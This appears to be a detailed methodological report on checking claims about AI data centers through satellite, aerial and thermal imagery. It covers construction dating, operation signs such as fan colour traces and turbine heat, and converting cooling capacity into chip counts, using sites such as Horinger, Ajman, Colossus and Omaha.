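The large building at a site's coordinates may be a warehouse or a factory rather than a data center. Epoch AI looks for three features together: cooling equipment outside the building, rows of backup generators, and a substation. Cold stores have cooling equipment, hospitals have backup generators, and steel mills have substations, but few buildings other than data centers have all three on a large scale. The Federation adds that a large building with only trucks or loading areas around its edges is probably a warehouse.

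Cooling units, which have fans, stand around the hall or on its roof. Generators have no fans, and a sharp image may show their exhaust stacks. A substation in the United States usually looks like an open gray slab with boxes, thin steel frames and cables on it. The largest boxes are transformers, which change the voltage. A similar yard without transformers is probably a switchyard, which only reroutes power.

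In China, builders often put the substation inside a rectangular building, so a checker has to look for cables coming out of the building. The Huawei campus at Horinger also encloses its backup generators, and someone expecting open rows of pale boxes might overlook them. In the Gulf, heat is one reason to put substations indoors. At Ajman, the local utility's power station is in a white-roofed rectangular building northwest of the data center, and a newcomer could mistake it for a small warehouse.

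The Federation based its guidelines mainly on American sites run by leading AI developers and warns that the features vary. It also gives coordinates for known data centers elsewhere, including one in Dubai and an Alibaba site in Zhangjiakou, northern China. A checker can use these to compare an unfamiliar building with a known one in the same country.

Cooling, backup power and a grid connection do not together prove that a data center is used for AI, because one that stores photographs and runs websites needs them too. AI chips use more power per rack, so an AI hall needs more cooling for its size. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's builders began clearing land for all three zones at Horinger in October 2023. The West and South Zones later got enough cooling to suggest AI work, but the North Zone did not. Counting the whole campus would therefore overstate the size of the AI data center. Analysts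 also use cooling equipment to estimate computing capacity, but a rough comparison between buildings is enough to spot a difference like this one.

### Where identification fails

A substation beside a data hall may serve something else. At Colossus, the northeastern substation existed before xAI's connection and supplied only 8 of the 150 megawatts the site was receiving in May 2025. A checker who assumed that a neighboring substation fed only the data center could misjudge the data center's power supply and boundaries. Visible cables to the hall would be evidence that the substation supplies it, but their absence proves little because cables may run underground.

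The opposite mistake is to reject a site because its power source is missing from the image. For Colossus 2, its second large data center in Memphis, xAI installed gas turbines across the state border in Mississippi, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*.

Amazon's standard buildings are difficult to identify as AI data centers for a different reason. They have no obvious cooling fans outside, but Epoch AI says that such a building can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips, Amazon's own AI processors. Epoch AI's notes on Canton mention chillers, but it lists the cooling type at both Canton and Ridgeland as unknown. A checker who insisted on obvious fans might have rejected both sites, which Epoch AI estimates at 214,000 and 171,000 H100e respectively. For these buildings, comparing the site with a known Amazon design is more useful than applying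 the general rule. Epoch AI expects the design to become less viable as AI equipment uses more power in the same space.

Small sites are even harder to identify. The Federation's guide covers data centers of at least 50 to 100 megawatts. Smaller ones can occupy existing buildings in cities or on industrial estates and show nothing distinctive from above. Five thousand Blackwells would need only about ten megawatts, at roughly two kilowatts each including their share of the servers and network. The several thousand chips in The Information's report on DeepSeek could therefore have been running in a building that a satellite search would miss.

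A checker can find a real AI data center on a shared campus and still be wrong about which company uses it or what kind of work it does. *Data Centers 2026* cites an estimate that Google's sites around Columbus, Ohio, exceed one gigawatt, with only about 500 megawatts for AI. In Ulanqab, the Chinese operator VNET has a campus that it describes as oriented toward large language models. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* lists ByteDance, TikTok's creator, as only the possible owner and user of the chips. Someone searching Ulanqab for DeepSeek's data center could find this campus, correctly conclude that it was built for AI, and wrongly attribute it to DeepSeek. The user might not even be in China, since many AI supercomputers are available remotely, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025).

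### What absence from a database means

A checker can save time by looking in Epoch AI's data center database before searching any images. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) announced the database with 13 American sites, which held about 15 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, it covered 86 sites and an estimated 44 percent of capacity by September 2026, and Epoch AI later raised the number of sites to 99. The estimate for 3 December 2026 is 46 percent, with a 90 percent interval from 30 to 79 percent. The interval is wide because Epoch AI compares the capacity it has found with its estimate of total capacity, which it bases on chip sales, and both numbers are uncertain.

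The 46 percent is a share of computing capacity, and the group mostly prioritizes larger sites, so it probably covers a much smaller share of all AI data centers. With some exceptions, it also leaves out data centers that were operating before 2024, and it includes planned ones only after construction has started.

Coverage of China was especially thin in the 86-site version. Globaia's *The Build-out*, which maps the same data, counted three Chinese sites and explained that this reflects what open sources can verify, not where companies are building. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso 2025) reports that China had 633 hyperscale and large data centers in 2023. The database is clearly not a complete list of Chinese data centers, but three out of 633 is not a meaningful coverage rate, because many of the 633 may do no AI work.

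Suppose a checker thinks a claimed site has a 50 percent chance of existing, and that a real site would have a 46 percent chance of being listed in the database. If the site is not listed, the probability that it exists falls to (0.5 × 0.54) / (0.5 × 0.54 + 0.5), or about 35 percent. If a small Chinese site would have only a 5 percent chance of being listed, its absence lowers the probability only to about 49 percent.

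A checker's own search can provide stronger evidence of absence if it covers the whole area with recent, clear images and the claimed site would be too large to miss. If a full sweep of the 475 squares in Madison County found no large building or cleared land, a claim that a finished one-gigawatt campus stood there would probably be false. Failing to find a ten-megawatt data center in Ulanqab would be very weak evidence of absence, even if nobody had tried to hide it.

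## Dating construction and telling whether a site is running

A data center at the right coordinates supports a claim about a training run only if it was operating during the training, so a checker needs to know when construction finished and when the owner turned on the machines. A satellite is unlikely to have photographed either moment, so the checker normally dates each event to the period between an image taken before it and one taken after it.

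### Brackets and the order of construction

An image can refute a claim that something was finished by a certain date only if it was taken after that date. Suppose a company says it finished a roof by 1 June. An image from May that shows the finished roof confirms the claim. If the May image shows no finished roof, the builders may still have finished it in the last days of the month. An image from July without a finished roof would refute the claim, because builders rarely remove a new roof.

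Construction also follows a fairly regular order, so a checker can draw conclusions about stages that no image shows. The Federation of American Scientists lists eight stages, from clearing the land to commissioning (testing equipment before normal use).

| Stage | What appears from above | Images that normally show it |
|---|---|---|
| Clearing | Bare earth in place of fields or trees | Free images at ten meters |
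| Laying out the hall | An outline on the ground, new tracks, fenced yards | Free images for the outline, sharper ones for the rest |
| Foundations | A dark base layer, then pale concrete | Sharp images |
| Steel frame | Thin metal lines above the concrete | Sharp images |
| Roof | A large, even, usually pale surface | Free images |
| Cladding | Outer walls | Sharp images taken at an angle |
| Cooling and power supply | Fans, generators, transformers | Images at 50 centimeters or better |
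| Commissioning | Turning fans, vapor, heat | Sharp or thermal images |

If an image shows a roof, the frame below it must already be up. A hall needs cooling to run, so one without cooling equipment is probably not running, even if its walls look finished.

The stages overlap, though, and builders can pour concrete at one end of a hall while they put up steel at the other. Progress can differ even more between neighboring buildings. In February 2025, Building 4 at Huawei's Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia lacked only several cooling towers, while Building 5 in the same zone was a shell under construction, so a single date for the campus would have been wrong for at least one of them. Builders also pause work, as Epoch AI found they did in January 2025 on the second phase of Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin. A finishing date projected from the earlier pace would have been too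 early.

### Khazna's announcements at Ajman

Khazna's October 2024 claim that it had broken ground at Ajman held up much better than its later claim about the steelwork.

On 3 May 2024, the site had two fenced construction yards and some white storage units, and nobody had yet announced a data center there. The Sentinel-2 image of 14 October shows a dark line of disturbed ground, so digging started sometime in the 164 days between those dates. The wide range doesn't matter here, because Khazna claimed only to have started by 15 October.

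On 21 April 2025, Khazna announced that the "steel structures" were complete. The Federation's argument relies on the 3 April image of unfinished foundations. The image makes the announcement hard to believe but doesn't refute it, because Khazna could in principle have finished the foundations and put up all the steel in the 18 days between the two dates.

The later images rule out a complete frame in April, unless somebody took part of it down before August, and nothing in the images suggests that. On 28 May and 10 June, pale material, probably concrete slabs, lay over the dark foundation layer, which was probably asphalt or a waterproofing membrane. By 22 August, four months after the announcement, thin metal supports stood on much of the foundation, but the easternmost part was still exposed.

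So the earliest the frame could have been completed is 22 August. The latest date is less clear. A free Sentinel-2 image from 13 November shows significant progress on the roof. If the roof covered the eastern end by then, the frame was finished at some point in the 83 days between those dates. Otherwise, a later image is needed to establish the latest date.

The Federation acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something other than the building's frame by "steel structures". The company planned 20 data halls at Ajman, so the announcement could have referred to the steel for the first few. It could also have referred to steel parts finished in a workshop but not yet put up. Most readers would probably have taken the phrase to mean the frame, and on that reading the announcement was false. A checker should report what the images show (an incomplete frame on 22 August) separately from the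 judgment that the announcement was wrong, which depends on what "steel structures" meant. The Federation suggests that the company was optimistic or timed the release to look further ahead than it was, but images can't distinguish either of these from careless wording.

In October 2024, Khazna said the site would be operational by the third quarter of 2025 and complete within 15 months, or by about January 2026. When the August image was taken, less than six weeks of that quarter remained and part of the foundation was still uncovered. Khazna had already revised the schedule by then. Its April announcement, which overstated the steelwork, gave December 2026 as the end of the "initial project phase". That is 26 months after the project's launch, well inside the normal range of 18 to 30 months. A checker should therefore test each statement in a press release separately, because the same release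 can contain both a false milestone and a realistic forecast.

### Dating a picture from its shadows

Pictures on social media or in company brochures are often undated. A checker may still be able to place one in a series by using the length of a shadow to estimate the height of the sun, and from that the date.

Suppose a 10-meter pole at 40.4° north, roughly the latitude of Horinger, casts a 12-meter shadow at solar noon, when the sun is at its highest. The tangent of the sun's angle above the horizon is 10/12, so the angle is 39.8°. At solar noon, this angle equals 90° minus the latitude plus the sun's declination, which is the latitude where the sun is directly overhead. The declination ranges from 23.4° north in June to 23.4° south in December, with southern values counted as negative. In this example, the declination is 39.8 − (90 − 40.4), or −9.8°. According to an astronomical table,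 the sun reaches this declination around 23 February and again around 18 October.

If the checker measures the shadow 5 percent too long, at 12.6 meters, the sun's angle comes out at 38.4° instead of 39.8°. The declination changes by a little under 0.4° a day at that time of year, so the error shifts the date by about four days. An error of this size is realistic. A 12-meter shadow is 24 pixels long in a 50-centimeter image, so misplacing its end by one pixel changes its length by about 4 percent. Shipping containers are more common than poles of known height, but they are only about 2.6 meters high. A container's shadow would be six pixels long, and a one-pixel error would shift the date by about twelve days.

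The precision of the date also depends on the season. Around 21 December, the sun's declination hardly changes from day to day, so with the same 5 percent error a checker could only place the picture between early December and early January.

Most satellite images are not taken at solar noon, and a wrong time can cause a larger dating error than a wrong measurement. At 10:30 solar time on 23 February, the same pole casts a 13.9-meter shadow. Someone who assumed it was noon would date the image to about 11 February, twelve days too early. Checking the shadow's direction guards against this mistake, because at this latitude a shadow points due north at solar noon and west of north in the morning.

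The shadow fits two dates in each year, and the order of construction can help to choose between them. Suppose the dates are in February and October, and the picture shows a finished roof. If an image dated 5 December 2025 shows the same building without a finished roof, the picture can't be from October 2025, and the earliest date that fits is February 2026. October 2026 also remains possible unless another detail rules it out, such as a crane in the picture that had left the site by that summer.

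### Fans, vapor and cars at Horinger

The Federation considers optical images better for tracking construction than operation, because the outside of a data center changes little after construction ends. Epoch AI still uses these images to estimate when each building at Horinger began operating. It looks for spinning fans on the cooling towers and water vapor above them, and checks whether cranes have left and cars have arrived.

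A turning fan can leave colored traces in a satellite image because many satellites don't record all the colors at the same instant. The sensor has separate rows of detectors for red, green and blue light, and as the satellite moves forward, each row passes over a given spot a fraction of a second after the one before. Software then overlays the three records. A parked truck lines up in all three and keeps its true color, but a fan blade moves between records, so its red, green and blue versions don't line up and the image shows colored patches that aren't on the real fan.

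A running fan can also leave no such trace. Suppose it turns twice a second and the sensor records red a tenth of a second before blue. The fan turns 72° in that time. If it has five evenly spaced blades, each blade moves exactly to where the next one was, and the fan looks stationary. Exposure and lighting matter too, so a lack of color on some fans doesn't prove that they are off.

False positives are also possible. If the software has aligned the three records badly, everything in the picture will have colored edges. The checker should look at fixed objects near the fans, such as generator housings. If they have the same fringes, the color on the fans isn't evidence that they are spinning. Strong wind can also turn a fan that nobody has switched on.

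Epoch AI judged Building 1 structurally complete in an image from 24 February 2025. In an image from 11 June, it found colored traces on some of the cooling tower fans and concluded that the building was operational. The June image gives only the latest date by which the building had started running. The February image isn't evidence that it was idle then, because a structurally complete building may already be running.

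The evidence for Building 4 is better. On 5 March 2026, its cooling towers had arrived, but a crane still stood over the building and no vapor was visible. Epoch AI concluded that the building was not yet running at full capacity. By 12 May, the structure was complete, some fans had colored traces, and cars were parked between the main building and the enclosure for the backup generators. The two dates therefore place the start of full operation within a 68-day window.

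The March end of this bracket is weaker than the May end. A cooling tower releases warm, moist air, which condenses into a visible plume when the air outside is cold, but on a warm, dry day a tower can run without one. Epoch AI saw vapor above some of the towers at Building 1 on 5 March, so the weather that day allowed plumes to form. That makes the lack of plumes at Building 4 stronger evidence that the building wasn't running, though a few of its halls could still have been running at a low load. The bracket can therefore count against a claim that somebody used the whole of Building 4 in January 2026, but not against a claim that somebody used a small part of it.

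Parked cars are the weakest of these signs. The Federation says that vehicles alone show little more than that staff are probably on site, and construction workers drive cars too. At Building 4, the cars are useful evidence mainly because they were parked in a space the builders no longer seemed to need.

Analysts have to judge how many turning fans are enough to show that a building is running. Epoch AI's *Meta Huntsville*, an entry on a Meta site in Alabama, notes color on a few fans at Building 1 but counts no working capacity, because construction equipment and unfinished land next door suggested that construction was still in its final phase. Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* reports color on many fans and cars at the entrances of a site in Utah, and calls this strong evidence that two buildings are operational. Both judgments are sensible, since engineers test cooling systems before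 the computers go into service. But Epoch AI doesn't give a threshold, and another analyst could reasonably choose a different date for a building with color on a third of its fans.

Documents can fill gaps in the images. Building 2 at Horinger was structurally complete on 7 June 2026 but still had some construction equipment around it. A local government announcement later reported a completion filing on about 23 September. Epoch AI allows three more months for installing servers, so it estimates that the building will start running on about 22 December. That date is a forecast, so a checker should record it separately from Building 4's date, which comes from images of running fans.

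### What thermal images add

A thermal image can show a working hall as warmer than an idle one, even at night. The main obstacle has been resolution. Thermal images from the American Landsat satellites are free, but their sensor has a resolution of about 100 meters, so a hall 300 meters long spans three pixels and its heat blends with that of its neighbors. At HotSat-2's best resolution of 3.5 meters, the same hall spans about 86 pixels. That should be enough to tell which of two adjacent halls is warm, and perhaps which bank of cooling units is working, but not to count fans, since even a cooling tower fan 5.5 meters across would span only about a pixel and a half.

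SatVu, the British company that operates HotSat-2, promises much more. Its *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026), addressed to investors, describes changes in heat as "objective, timestamped proof" that a site has moved from construction to operation, often visible days or weeks before a public announcement. The company published this in January 2026, more than two months before HotSat-2's launch, and included no test against known starting dates. It also advertises monitoring that works regardless of weather, but clouds block thermal infrared as they block visible light, so that can't be true of any single image. The Federation is more cautious. It says the heat of halls, chillers and substations could be visible at 3.5 meters, and lists the subject for future research.

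Nuclear monitoring provides some evidence that thermal images can help show whether a site is running. Stanford HAI's *Thermal Satellite Imagery for the Detection and Monitoring of Nuclear Weapons* (2024), a seminar announcement, describes how analysts and students at Stanford University compared images from the HotSat-1 satellite with optical images and other open sources. They concluded that a dormant North Korean reactor was now "likely" operational. That conclusion was tentative and did not rest on heat alone.

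A single thermal image can mislead, because sunlight heats dark roofs and bare metal emits so little infrared that it looks colder than it is. Evaporative cooling towers carry off much of their heat in water vapor, so their surfaces may be only slightly warm even at full load. A checker should prefer night images and compare the hall with a similar nearby building known to be idle, and with the same hall before it was completed.

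Even real heat from the cooling system may come from a test. SynMax, which sells satellite and thermal-drone monitoring, expects the first heat from two new units at a data center it follows to be intermittent or partial, because engineers will be testing the systems before handover. If that is right, the first warm image marks the beginning of commissioning, and a checker needs warm images from several dates to show regular operation.

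Drones and aircraft can get much closer than satellites. Epoch AI sometimes uses drone video and thermal images to find out when a site is running, and the video can show whether the fans are turning.

### The gas turbines in Memphis

The best-known use of thermal images at an AI data center concerned its power supply. In 2024, xAI could not get enough grid electricity for its Colossus data center in Memphis, so it brought in gas turbines. According to Gas Outlook, the company applied for air permits in January 2025, but only for 15 turbines that it said would be permanent.

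The aerial photographs of 31 March 2025, which show 35 turbines, come from the Southern Environmental Law Center, an environmental legal group. Its *New images reveal Elon Musk’s xAI datacenter has nearly doubled its number* puts the turbines' combined generating capacity at 422 megawatts, almost as much as a gas power plant in nearby Brownsville.

Sources disagree about what permits xAI held at that point. The Federation says the company had been offered permits for 15 temporary turbines in 2024. But in April 2025, the campaigners asked the county health department to reject a pending application and said xAI was operating without any permit. Gas Outlook's account agrees with theirs. Most likely, 15 was the number in the application, and xAI held no permit when the photographer flew over. The Federation itself dates the approval of 15 permanent turbines to July 2025.

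A photograph of 35 turbines doesn't show that all 35 are running. 512 Pixels reported that Memphis's mayor, Paul Young, claimed in mid-April that only 15 were in use. At the average capacity of about 12 megawatts each, 15 turbines could supply roughly 180 megawatts, while all 35 could supply roughly 420.

The Law Center then had the site photographed from an airplane again, this time with a handheld thermal camera, as Floodlight's *Inside the reporting* describes. The images showed 33 of the 35 turbines emitting heat. In a press release of 8 May, the Southern Environmental Law Center (2025) contrasted this with local officials' claims that 15 were operating. Willison (2025), a software developer's blog, repeats The Guardian's count of 33. These reports appear to rely on one flight, so a checker should count them as one source.

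It is much more likely that nearly all of the turbines were running during the flight than that only 15 were. A turbine stays warm for a while after it stops, but 18 turbines would have to have stopped shortly before the flight for only 15 to have been running. The mayor's statement and the flight may also have been on different days, which could explain the difference. Turbines are easier to check by their heat than data halls, because their exhaust is hundreds of degrees hot and each one stands separately in the open.

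The images could not settle the separate dispute over whether xAI broke the law. The Law Center argued that so many turbines, with such emissions, needed a permit for a major source of pollution. Willison quotes a webinar in which Lynn, a consultant for xAI, said that temporary sources may stay for up to 364 days and "are not subject to permitting requirements". On that reading, legality depends on how long the turbines had been there, which can be checked with a date bracket. The campaigners say that the data center began operations in June 2024. Even if all 35 turbines had arrived on 1 June, they would have been there for 303 days when the photographer flew over on 31 March, which is within the consultant's limit. The photograph could therefore show a breach only if the exemption didn't apply.

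The same argument came up again across the state border in Southaven, Mississippi, where xAI set up turbines to power Colossus 2. The Senate Environment and Public Works Committee's *xAI operated dozens of unpermitted gas turbines in vulnerable communities* says that the company brought in 27 of them late in 2025 and ran them on the trailers they had arrived on. On 15 January 2026, the US Environmental Protection Agency clarified that such turbines need permits. Nearly two weeks later, the nonprofit newsroom Floodlight took thermal images by drone that showed at least 15 still running, according to DroneXL (2026). Floodlight published the footage in *A different set of rules*.

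Mississippi's environmental regulator replied that the turbines were portable equipment and exempt under state law, and the federal agency referred questions about permits back to the state. In February, the NAACP, a civil rights organization, sent xAI a notice of intent to sue, which Earthjustice published. The NAACP later sued and asked for a preliminary injunction, according to Earthjustice's *NAACP Asks Court for Emergency Action to Stop Illegal Air Pollution*. The two sides disagreed about what the law required of turbines that everyone could see, so neither case depended much on whether the turbines were hot.

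The turbine count at Southaven went out of date within months. Scientific American reports that by July 2026 state regulators had found 69 temporary turbines there, more than double the number the company had previously acknowledged. A turbine count is therefore of little use without the date it was made.

### Operation and computation

Hot turbines in Memphis show that xAI was generating power, and turning fans at Horinger show that Huawei was cooling something, but neither shows what the computers were calculating. The thermal image that SatVu (2025) released to demonstrate its view of data centers shows a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. Bitcoin-mining chips need power and cooling as AI chips do, so someone who saw only the heat could not tell the mine from an AI data center.

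Heat also can't identify which chips a site uses. Epoch AI believes that Horinger runs on Huawei's Ascend processors, but it bases this on company disclosures and the availability of chips.

A warm hall in Ulanqab during the months when DeepSeek trained V4 would be evidence only that the site was running then. A hall that stayed cold on clear nights throughout those months, with its fans still and no cooling towers, would be far more informative because it would rule out training there.

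## Estimating how many chips a site can hold

Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, which a data center has to remove as fast as the chips produce it. A checker can therefore use the capacity of a building's cooling equipment to estimate roughly how much power the computers inside could use, and so how many chips of a given type the building could support. Epoch AI relies heavily on this method to estimate the size of the sites in its database.

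### From fans to IT power

The analyst first has to identify the type of cooling. An air-cooled chiller works like a refrigerator, drawing heat out of the building's water and blowing it into the outside air. A cooling tower lets some of the water evaporate, which removes much more heat for the same fan area. The analyst then counts the units and the fans on each one, and measures the fans' diameter and each unit's floor space. To convert these measurements into megawatts, Epoch AI fitted one model for chillers and another for cooling towers, using the specifications of hundreds of products.

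Two formulas follow:

IT power = heat removed per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead allows for heat from things other than the computing equipment, such as power supplies and lighting. Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the most power the whole facility can draw divided by the most its computing equipment can draw. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon) and 1.4 for everyone else, unless it has better evidence about a site. Google's data centers had an average PUE of 1.09 over 2025. Peak values should be a little higher than averages because hot days require more cooling.

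The cooling equipment has to remove more heat than the computers produce, but less than the facility's total power, so the cooling overhead lies between 1 and the peak PUE. Choosing the wrong value in that range changes the estimate of IT power by at most 20 percent at a hyperscaler's site and 40 percent elsewhere.

### From IT power to chips

The next formula divides the IT power by the power that each installed chip needs:

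Number of chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

| Factor | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling overhead | Heat to be removed, divided by IT power | Between 1 and the peak PUE |
| Peak PUE | Facility power capacity divided by IT power capacity | 1.2 for hyperscalers, 1.4 for others |
| Chip power | Rated power of one AI chip alone | From data sheets; about 1.2 kilowatts for an Nvidia B200 |
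| Server overhead | Power of an AI server divided by the power of its AI chips | From data sheets for Nvidia; about 1.53 for others |
| IT overhead | All IT power divided by the power of the AI servers | 1.14 |
| Both overheads multiplied | Used for chips not made by Nvidia | 1.74 |
| Peak performance of one H100 | 8-bit operations per second | 1.979 × 10¹⁵ |

The combined factor of 1.74 comes from the GB200 NVL72, an Nvidia server that holds 72 Blackwell-generation B200 chips. An installed B200 therefore needs about 1.2 × 1.74, or 2.09 kilowatts, and a building with 100 megawatts of IT power could support about 48,000 of them. A B200 has about 2.5 times the peak performance of an H100, so the building's capacity would be roughly 120,000 H100e.

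Misreading a data sheet can double the result. Nvidia usually advertises performance "with sparsity", a shortcut that lets a chip skip some of the zeros in a calculation. Most work can't use the shortcut, so Epoch AI halves these figures. The name GB200 causes a similar problem, because one GB200 contains two B200 chips. According to Epoch AI, people in the industry who write "50,000 GB200 NVL72 chips" usually mean 50,000 B200s. If they meant 50,000 NVL72 servers, the site would contain 3.6 million chips and need about 7.5 gigawatts, so a rough power estimate can rule that reading out.

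The formula also requires a chip type, which the image doesn't show. If no document names the chips, Epoch AI infers the type from its estimates of what each company has bought, and assumes that chips go into service one quarter after their sale. For example, it assumes that a Microsoft data center running by the second quarter of 2025 uses B200s. Epoch AI bases its estimates of the largest American buyers' Nvidia chip purchases on Nvidia's disclosures, analysts' figures and the buyers' capital spending.

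This procedure assumes that a building holds whatever chips its owner was probably buying at the time. That assumption would be wrong for a company that moved old chips into a new hall or bought smuggled ones. To use the procedure at a DeepSeek site, a checker would have to assume which chips DeepSeek owned, which is the point in dispute in the claim of February 2026.

### Google's towers in Omaha

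Epoch AI tested its cooling model on a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska. An aerial picture shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and the model estimates their combined capacity at 210.5 megawatts, or about 30 megawatts per tower. A permit document gives a nominal capacity of 144,480 gallons of water a minute. The cooling industry counts three gallons a minute as one "cooling tower ton", equal to 4,396 watts of heat, so the permit figure converts to 144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 watts, or about 212 megawatts. The two results differ by less than 1 percent. The permit figure also divides evenly by seven, into 20,640 gallons a minute per tower, which suggests it describes the same seven towers.

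However, the permit states a flow of water, and converting flow to heat requires an assumption about how much the water cools in the tower. The industry's conversion is based on a drop of 10 degrees Fahrenheit (5.6 degrees Celsius). With a drop of 15 degrees Fahrenheit, the same flow would carry away about 318 megawatts. The test is therefore good evidence that the model can predict a tower's nominal rating from its fans, but it doesn't establish how much heat the building produces.

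The difference matters in Omaha, where Epoch AI's directory entry, *Google Omaha*, lists only 79 megawatts of IT power for each building. Dividing 210.5 megawatts by 1.2, the highest cooling overhead that fits Epoch AI's default for Google, gives 175 megawatts, more than twice as much. Google may have installed spare towers so that it can repair one without shutting down computers, or sized the equipment for later chips that use more power. Epoch AI evidently gave other evidence more weight. A result based only on a count of fans is better treated as closer to an upper limit than to a best estimate.

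The Omaha entry also shows how much an estimate depends on the assumed chip. Epoch AI gives every building the same 79 megawatts but assumes a newer mix of TPUs, Google's own AI chips, in each successive one. It estimates 40,000 H100e for Building 1, 111,000 for Building 3, and about 401,000 for Building 5, which it expects in 2028. The Building 5 estimate is ten times the one for Building 1, with the same power.

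### How large the errors are

Epoch AI has compared its model's predictions with other evidence about the same sites, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips. The predictions were between 77 and 118 percent of these reference values. Further analysis suggests that 80 percent of Epoch AI's IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For an estimate of 100 megawatts, this means an 80 percent chance that the true value is between 71 and 140 megawatts.

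These figures probably make the model look somewhat better than it is. Epoch AI acknowledges that its largest error was higher at first, and that it then tuned the model partly on the reference data. A model naturally fits the cases used to tune it. A fairer test would be to publish estimates for new sites before anyone looked at their permits, and then compare the estimates with the permits.

Manufacturers' specifications allow for larger errors. The same cooling unit can remove anywhere from half to twice as much heat as the model predicts, depending on the conditions under which it runs. For example, a cooling tower removes more heat when the water arrives hot and the air is cool and dry. Fan speed matters too, and the Federation of American Scientists points out that an analyst can count the fans but can't determine their speed. Epoch AI says it hasn't seen errors as large as a factor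 of two in practice.

Mistaking one type of cooling for another can be worse. When Epoch AI applied its cooling tower model to Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, it got 1.5 gigawatts, which it recognized as unrealistic for a building of that size. The equipment turned out to be air-cooled condensers, which don't evaporate water and so remove much less heat per fan. An error of 50 percent would have been harder to notice, so a checker who is unsure of the cooling type should calculate and report the power for each plausible type.

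The model can't be used for some buildings. Epoch AI doesn't apply it to Amazon's standard design, and the Federation notes that water-cooled chillers are usually indoors. The model may also work poorly for new designs. Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus to rival US Stargate* describes Envision's Galaxy campus in Ulanqab, where liquid-cooled and air-cooled servers share one water loop and don't need a central chiller plant. The heat still has to leave the building, so there should be some equipment outside, but a formula fitted to ordinary chillers could misjudge it badly.

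### Substations, generators and announced capacities

Because the cooling estimate can be so far off, a checker should compare it with evidence that doesn't depend on counting fans. Epoch AI found six sources on the power capacity of OpenAI's Stargate data center in Abilene, Texas. Some of the figures were reported directly, and others were estimated from cooling equipment or chips. They range from 139 to 190 megawatts of total facility power per building, and Epoch AI judged 147 megawatts the most trustworthy.

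The highest figure is only 1.37 times the lowest, which is reassuring, but the sources aren't fully independent. The builder would have sized the cooling, the power supply and the backup for the same planned load, so the figures would agree even if the halls were half empty. They are good evidence of what the site can power, but weak evidence of what it is using.

The Abilene campus uses air-cooled chillers, which tend to have a higher peak PUE, so 1.4 is a reasonable assumption. At that value, 147 megawatts of facility power per building leaves 105 megawatts of IT power, or 840 megawatts across the eight buildings. This is close to the figure of approximately 820 megawatts that Tom's Hardware gives for the campus. One building would have enough power for about 50,000 B200s but far too little for 100,000, so a checker could use the estimate to decide which number of B200s somebody meant by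 "50,000 GB200s".

Substations limit how much power a site can take from the grid. At xAI's Colossus in Memphis, the local utility had published capacities of 8 megawatts for an existing substation and 150 megawatts for a planned one. An image from October 2025 shows a third, about as large on the ground as the 150-megawatt one, and the Federation of American Scientists inferred that it could also supply about 150 megawatts. This is consistent with the utility's statement in May 2025 that a substation was under construction to meet xAI's request for an additional 150 megawatts.

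The agreement is weaker evidence for the method than it may seem, because the utility published its figure five months before the satellite took the image, so the Federation was explaining a number that was already public. The comparison also relied on a substation of known capacity at the same site. A checker comparing substations in different countries, with different voltages and designs, could expect a larger error.

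The cooling at Colossus gives a much less precise estimate. The Federation reports that Epoch AI's estimates range from about 200 to 500 megawatts, which includes the published 300 megawatts but would also have included 450. The reported chip count provides another check. If all 200,000 chips were H100s, which draw 700 watts each, the combined overhead of 1.74 would give 244 megawatts of IT power, and a peak PUE of 1.4 would give 341 megawatts for the facility, within 14 percent of the published figure. Substations alone can understate a site's power, though, so it helps to look for on-site generation, such as xAI's gas turbines.

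Air quality permits often list the number of backup generators and the capacity of each. Companies often install enough generators to carry the full load, and when they do, the total capacity is close to the facility's peak power. However, Epoch AI warns that backup capacity is sometimes much lower than peak power, increasingly so at the largest AI data centers, so a low generator total alone can't refute a high estimate.

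The same arithmetic can test announcements. Envision's claim that its Ulanqab campus supports a million AI chips probably refers to Galaxy, which Tom's Hardware says will have up to 800 megawatts of IT capacity by the end of 2027. That is 800 watts per chip including all overheads, which leaves about 460 watts for the chip itself. A B200 draws more than twice that, so 800 megawatts would support only about 383,000 of them. The announcement can be right only if Envision was counting weaker chips or a later expansion. The 120 megawatts Envision had built by the autumn could support about 57,000 B200s.

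### How 170 megawatts at Horinger becomes 81,000 H100e

For Huawei's Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia, the analysts had fewer documents and relied more on cooling. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated 286 megawatts of IT power capacity across four buildings in the West and South Zones. They left out the North Zone, whose buildings look almost identical apart from their cooling. In an image from August 2026, one North Zone building has three cooling towers and several small chillers on its roof, while its neighbor has no visible cooling equipment. The equipment hadn't changed for at least six months, so the builders had probably finished installing it.

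Cooling equipment also varies between the buildings. Epoch AI estimates 45 megawatts for Building 4 and 83 for Building 5, which is in the same zone. Estimating power from roof area alone would miss this difference, though roof area would be the better guide if some of the extra equipment at Building 5 is spare.

The 286 megawatts fall to 170 because one of the four buildings wasn't yet running and because Epoch AI multiplies the capacity of every building by about 76 percent, the reported share of racks in use. That figure covers the whole Horinger New Area, a development zone that also contains other companies' data centers, so Huawei's AI halls may be fuller or emptier. The three running buildings would have about 224 megawatts and 107,000 H100e if all their racks were in use, and about 112 megawatts and 53,000 H100e if half were.

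To convert power into a chip count, Cottier and Bye inferred the chip types from what Huawei was selling about four months before each building began operating. They assumed a mix of Huawei's Ascend 910C and the older 910B in the first building, and only 910Cs in the others. This gives about 105,000 of the 910C and 8,000 of the 910B, or roughly 1.5 kilowatts of IT power per chip. Based on Huawei's disclosures, a 910C is equivalent to about 0.76 H100e (unrelated to the 76 percent rack occupancy). The 910Cs account for about 80,000 H100e, and the 910Bs bring the total to 81,000.

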